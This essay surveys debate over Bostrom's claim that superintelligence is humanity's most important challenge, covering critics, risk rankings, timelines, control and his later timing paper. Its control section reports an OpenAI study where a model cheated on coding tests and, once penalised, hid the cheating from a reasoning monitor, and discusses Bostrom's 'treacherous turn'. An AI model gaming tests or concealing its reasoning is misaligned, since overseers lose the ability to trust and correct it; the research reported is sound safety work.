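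Goertzel makes a similar criticism of instrumental convergence. Bostrom expects it of a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents, and Goertzel asks whether that means 90% of them or 0.01%. He suspects that the hedges make Bostrom's statements impossible to refute while the tone still suggests doom. Chapter 8, for instance, is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", but Goertzel reads its answer as only "maybe". He concedes that Bostrom never says outright that ordinary AI development would probably kill everyone.

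Another critic, Maciej Ceglowski, said in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* that Bostrom's book argues from modest assumptions that an intelligence explosion is "both dangerous and inevitable". Bostrom thought one likely enough to plan for, but he did not call it inevitable.

Goertzel's complaint mostly doesn't apply to the full line in the preface. "Quite possibly" means only that there is a substantial possibility, and "probably the last" covers success as well as failure, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of disaster. The complaint applies better to Bailey's shortened quotation.

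Goertzel's view of other technologies is a bigger problem for Bostrom's claim. He thinks Bostrom plays down both dangers such as engineered pathogens and the help that advanced AI could give against them. He suggests an "AGI Nanny", a system that would police dangerous technologies while even more advanced AI emerged gradually. If such a system prevented more disasters than it caused, delaying AI could be the greater risk. Goertzel calls a superintelligence that destroys humanity "just one potentially troublesome aspect among many". He admits this is an intuition he can't prove, and thinks the same is true of Bostrom's view.

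### Vague definitions

In a Gresham College lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) objects that Bostrom declares AI dangerous "without any detailed diagnosis" of its methods, goals and successes. Wilks contrasts him with Joseph Weizenbaum, who also warned people about a program, his own conversation program ELIZA, but "at least he built it first". He also notes that Bostrom admits his preliminary definition of superintelligence is vague. Quillette (2024), looking back at the book after ten years, raises the related problem that abilities don't all rise together. Cats climb better than people but cannot manipulate symbols, while computers calculate superbly but, it argued, still lacked common sense. If intelligence has no single scale, it is hard to say when a machine greatly exceeds the human level.

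The philosopher David Chalmers had answered much of this in 2010. As Goertzel summarises him, the argument about superintelligence still works if intelligence is a confusing mixture of abilities, provided that technology can keep improving some of the important ones. A machine far better than people at research, strategy and persuasion could be dangerous even if it was bad at climbing. This answer defends the warning, but it leaves Bostrom's ranking of the challenge difficult to test, because it doesn't establish which abilities matter or how far a machine would have to surpass people in them.

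### Crawford and the people AI already harms

In the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* (2016), Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, names Bostrom and Musk but disputes their priorities rather than the preface line. She calls their warnings about superintelligence "hand-wringing" and a distraction from real problems with existing AI, which builds sexism and racism into systems that affect people at work, at home and in court.

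Her most serious example is software that estimates whether criminals will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk twice as often as black defendants. The company that made it kept its formulas secret, so judges could do little to find out how it reached its ratings. Crawford ends by observing that the loudest voices on superintelligence are affluent white men. For them, she writes, the biggest threat may be an "apex predator", whereas for people who already suffer from prejudice or exclusion "the threats are here".

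Hart took the worry about distraction seriously but found no evidence that it was happening. He thought the opposite more likely, since concern about superintelligence had also brought money and political attention to AI's present problems. His example was a new Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, whose $13 million in funding was secured largely by a sister organisation that studies existential risk. One centre is weak evidence because it doesn't show what the funders would otherwise have supported, and Crawford's charge has the same weakness.

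Even if nobody is distracted, Crawford's objection raises the question of whose interests a ranking reflects. Bostrom compares challenges by what they mean for humanity. A defendant whom a program wrongly rated as dangerous has good reason to put biased software first. She could still agree that superintelligence matters more for the species, since Bostrom's preface ranks challenges by importance and difficulty, not urgency. The two priorities conflict when they compete for the same money and researchers.

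More recent versions of the objection focus more on power and accountability. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, say they take both current and long-term risks seriously, but argue that extreme positions about superintelligence rest on weak analysis and hinder effective AI governance.

A December 2025 essay in Noema magazine is harsher. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes passages in which the essay denies that experts broadly agree superintelligence is "our most urgent problem", and attributes the idea's spread to a movement with money and access to power. That is a reason not to treat the idea's popularity as evidence for it, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. The essay also argues that spending on general AI development deprives other approaches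 of funding. This explains more clearly than Crawford did how the distraction would occur, but the spending in question is on building such systems, whereas Bostrom was asking for research on how to control them.

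## The points on which supporters and critics disagree

### Does superintelligence outrank nuclear war and pandemics?

Crawford compared superintelligence with harms that AI already causes. Bostrom's ranking also covers other dangers that could end or ruin humanity's future, and people who worry about all of them disagree on the order. In a July 2014 Guardian review, Caspar Henderson reported that some of Bostrom's colleagues ranked nuclear war higher.

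In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the best-known public statement on the subject. The signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement does not rank these three dangers, so a person who thinks AI is the least of them could sign it, as long as she thinks it deserves priority over ordinary problems.

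Noah Smith, an economics blogger, puts a different danger first. *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), his discussion with the technology writer Ramez Naam, covers how people could use AI to create deadly diseases, which Smith calls "the most pressing and important issue facing our species right now". He argues that natural viruses kill by accident as they reproduce, whereas a person with AI's help could design one to kill on purpose. This danger need not involve superintelligence, because a weaker system might be enough and a human supplies the bad intention. Solving Bostrom's control problem would not remove the danger either, because an attacker would want an AI that does exactly what its user wants.

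Much of the disagreement comes from having to weigh both how likely a disaster is and how permanent it would be. Nuclear war is clearly possible, since nuclear weapons exist and have been used in war. But it would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, while the failure Bostrom describes could not be undone. If there is a 10% chance of nuclear war this century and a 1% chance that such a war would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, the combined risk is 0.1%. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving and, if it does arrive, a 5% chance of causing permanent disaster, its risk is 2.5%, or twenty-five times as high. If those chances are instead 5% and 1%, its risk is 0.05%, half that of nuclear war.

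In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These estimates support Bostrom's view that superintelligence may be the most important challenge, but they are one person's judgement, and there is no record of past existential catastrophes to check them against.

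A challenge can also be important because of what people stand to gain from meeting it. Preventing a nuclear war would leave the world roughly as it was, while Bostrom says a friendly superintelligence could end disease and ageing. Counting such gains strengthens his case for ranking superintelligence above other challenges, though the 2023 Statement on AI Risk considers only extinction.

Better evidence could narrow this dispute without ending it. Research on how many people would survive a nuclear winter, or on how much AI helps someone trying to make a pathogen, would improve the estimates for the other dangers. The estimate for superintelligence depends on the next two disputes, over whether it will arrive and whether people could control it. Bostrom also recognizes other dangers. Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his July 2026 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, has a section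 on other existential risks.

### Is superintelligence a realistic prospect?

AI has advanced far beyond the systems that Geist described in 2015. The clearest example is its work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from a standard estimate. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had found a new related result while trying. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he and Claude had a proof. He had guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

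Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) records that the Lean community announced "full confidence" in the result the next day. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* within a week of the announcement. The Riemann hypothesis was the second famous problem solved that autumn. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, notes that OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, also found with a model's help.

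In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom illustrates a dangerous goal with an AI whose only final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis. It turns the Solar System into computing hardware, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. An AI has now helped to settle the hypothesis without hurting anyone, but this doesn't refute Bostrom, because his example requires a machine that has no other goal and is powerful enough to take whatever it needs. Claude had no such power and made no attempt to seize resources. Its behaviour in August also didn't look like that of a machine with a single goal. After failing to settle the hypothesis, it offered to write up what it had found and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Bostrom and his critics would both have expected a harmless proof from a system like this, so the proof is not evidence for either side.

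The proof is relevant to how far machines have come, but forecasters disagree about how soon superintelligence could follow. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board. Tom Reed summarises a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation.

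| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert | about 20% |
| Kokotajlo | the same | over 50% |
| Christiano | superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development | 1 in 3 |
| Irving | full-blown superintelligence | could come within two to three years |

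The rows are for different events, so the forecasts do not directly conflict. Christiano's figure also assumes there is no slowdown. A reader who accepts his figure but sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent superintelligence would put the chance of superintelligence arriving within the year at only about 27% (0.8 × 1/3). Irving gave his forecast in June, before the autumn's mathematical results. Erdil, the more sceptical of Patel's two guests, has a median of 2040 for full automation, but he and Kokotajlo agree that either of their probabilities is high enough for the world to need a serious plan.

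Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for a more moderate scepticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They don't dispute AI's progress, but they compare it with electricity and the internet, which were also transformative, and expect its largest effects to take decades because people and organisations change slowly. They also point to a gap between tasks that are easy to measure, such as exam questions, and the complex work that professionals do.

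The Riemann proof is on the favourable side of that gap, because a computer can check each step and identify the model's errors. A computer cannot do the same for a diplomatic strategy or a plan to reform a health service, at least not before the results are known. If AI continues to progress mostly on checkable tasks, it will not meet Bostrom's definition, however many theorems it proves. But this objection will be much weaker if models also start to outperform experts on open-ended work and to speed up AI research without people directing them.

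Events could prove Bostrom right more easily than they could prove him wrong. He set no deadline in the preface, so a decade of disappointing progress in AI would make his claim less likely without refuting it. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will affect society slowly, Bostrom could still be right about the danger, because a machine able to take control could do so without organisations first adopting it.

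### Is control so difficult, with only one chance?

Few people who expect superintelligence soon describe control as a solved problem. Patel reports that Christiano thinks fixing flaws in how laboratories reward and grade their models will help for the next few generations, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of working for superintelligence. A combination might do better. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.6³). But methods that depend on people judging a model's behaviour would probably fail together once the model could fool the judges. Irving is somewhat more hopeful. Reed writes that Irving thinks the companies' plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

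On the other side, Agar expects ordinary progress to solve the problem, and the good behaviour of current models gives that view some support. Patel says that today's AIs by and large "seem to be pretty nice", and that how much this matters is an important crux between Erdil and Kokotajlo.

An experiment at OpenAI offers evidence for both views. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making a program exit before all its tests had run. A second model that read the first one's written reasoning caught much of the cheating, because the first model often stated its plan. The researchers then penalised such statements during training. When the penalty was strong enough, the model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it.

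A model's good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if a badly motivated model would be likely to behave well too. Bostrom argued in the book that an unfriendly AI would cooperate while it was weak and turn on people only when it was strong enough to win, which he called a "treacherous turn". Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a model is safe, and a safe model passes a test 99% of the time. If an unsafe model would pass only 30% of the time, a pass raises her confidence that the model is safe to about 77%. If an unsafe model pretends well enough to pass 90% of the time, her confidence rises only to about 52%. The OpenAI experiment matters here because it shows that training can make bad behaviour harder to see.

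Tests of a method on present models are easier to interpret when the method fails, because failure is good evidence that it can't be trusted unchanged on a stronger model. A success shows only that the method works on systems that people can still inspect, correct and switch off.

The "one chance" claim also depends mainly on whether abilities rise gradually or abruptly. Laboratories now learn by trial and error, and OpenAI's researchers could measure the effects of their penalty and warn others about it. Bostrom claims that this stops once a system can resist correction. If abilities rise gradually, the last system people can safely correct will resemble the first one they can't, and the lessons from it should mostly still apply. If an intelligence explosion separates the two, they may not. Christiano fears an abrupt rise, and argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre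 could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. He also wants laboratories to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Otherwise China could steal the system partway through an explosion, and competition would then keep the laboratories from slowing down if they saw their own models going wrong.

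Researchers could make progress on this question by predicting which safety methods will fail on the next generation of models, then checking. A long run of correct predictions would make it more reasonable to trust a forecast about the step beyond human level, though nobody could test that forecast in advance on a system weak enough to be safe.

### Would it be the last challenge?

Supporters and critics of Bostrom's second sentence disagree about what would follow success. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). They say that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and that many hard decisions would then arrive close together. They ask which of these decisions people could leave to an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what people want.

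Some problems, such as how to cure a disease, could wait for a superintelligence, which will probably give a better answer than people can. Others need attention sooner. A small group might use AI that is well short of superintelligence to seize a country, and would already control it by the time a superintelligence could give advice. Waiting can also make agreements harder to reach. Countries might agree to share the resources of space while none of them knows which will get there first, but the leader would have less reason to agree afterwards.

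Christiano hopes that AIs will work out how to align a superintelligence during the intelligence explosion, but people would then be delegating the control problem, the most dangerous one, before they had established that the AIs were trustworthy. A technical solution also would not tell people what to aim for. In the conversation that Shortform summarises, Bostrom separates technical alignment, which means getting an AI to do what its makers intend, from the political question of whose values should guide it. A superintelligence could advise on that question, but somebody has to decide whose instructions it follows while it does so.

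Bostrom's wording lets him count all of these as parts of one challenge, but the more he includes, the less his claim helps anyone decide what to work on. In his later book *Deep Utopia* (2024), as Al-Sibai notes, he considers what would happen if AI fixed everything, including what would give people's lives meaning. That could also be called a challenge, though it would arise only if superintelligence went well.

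More evidence about how quickly AI will improve would help resolve part of this disagreement. If AI improved slowly, with years between systems that can transform weapons research and systems that can govern wisely, people would face many of the problems MacAskill and Moorhouse describe without help from the wiser systems. If superintelligence followed within months of human-level AI, there would be less time for separate challenges to appear. The rest of the disagreement is about whether to count these problems as separate challenges or as part of the one Bostrom describes.

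### Bostrom's position since 2025

Events have made Bostrom more confident about the technology. Al-Sibai reports that Bostrom said in 2025 that the world seemed to be "on the track towards" AI as intelligent as people, and that the speed of recent developments had impressed him.

Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, surprised some readers who knew him for his warnings. Bostrom (2026) writes that developing superintelligence is "more like undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" than like Russian roulette, and the condition he means is ordinary mortality. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies. Bostrom replied that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Import AI, 2026, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark).

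The paper weighs the risk of launching too early against the deaths that occur while people wait. In a simplified example, a woman has a 1% chance of dying in any year and would live for centuries if superintelligence went well. If a launch today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, her chance of reaching the good outcome is 80%. If a year of safety research would cut the risk to 15%, waiting raises her chance to about 84% (0.99 × 0.85), so she should wait. If a second year would cut the risk only to 14.5%, waiting again would lower her chance from 85% to 84.6%, so she should then prefer to launch.

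Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best course is to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reprints. He adds that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. He also finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best date for superintelligence earlier, and that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

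All of this depends on Bostrom's decision to count only the interests of people already alive, a restriction indicated by the paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. In an opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse the question from an impersonal perspective focused on minimising existential risk, and that finding the best timeline all things considered would require considering other important factors. Import AI headed its summary with the conclusion that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it", which omits the restriction much as Bailey omitted "quite possibly".

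Bostrom had adopted the impersonal perspective in the last sentence of *Superintelligence*, where he called the reduction of existential risk humanity's "principal moral priority". If future generations count, a permanent catastrophe is far worse than a few years' delay, and a longer wait is easier to justify. The paper is therefore compatible with the preface, since developing superintelligence could be the right choice and also the most dangerous thing humanity has ever done.

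According to Shortform, Bostrom told Joe Rogan that a short, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could vastly improve safety, but he doubted that companies and countries under competitive pressure would agree to one voluntarily. In a November 2026 interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he again favoured short pauses for safety and warned against indefinite delay. He also said his view of the risks had not changed.
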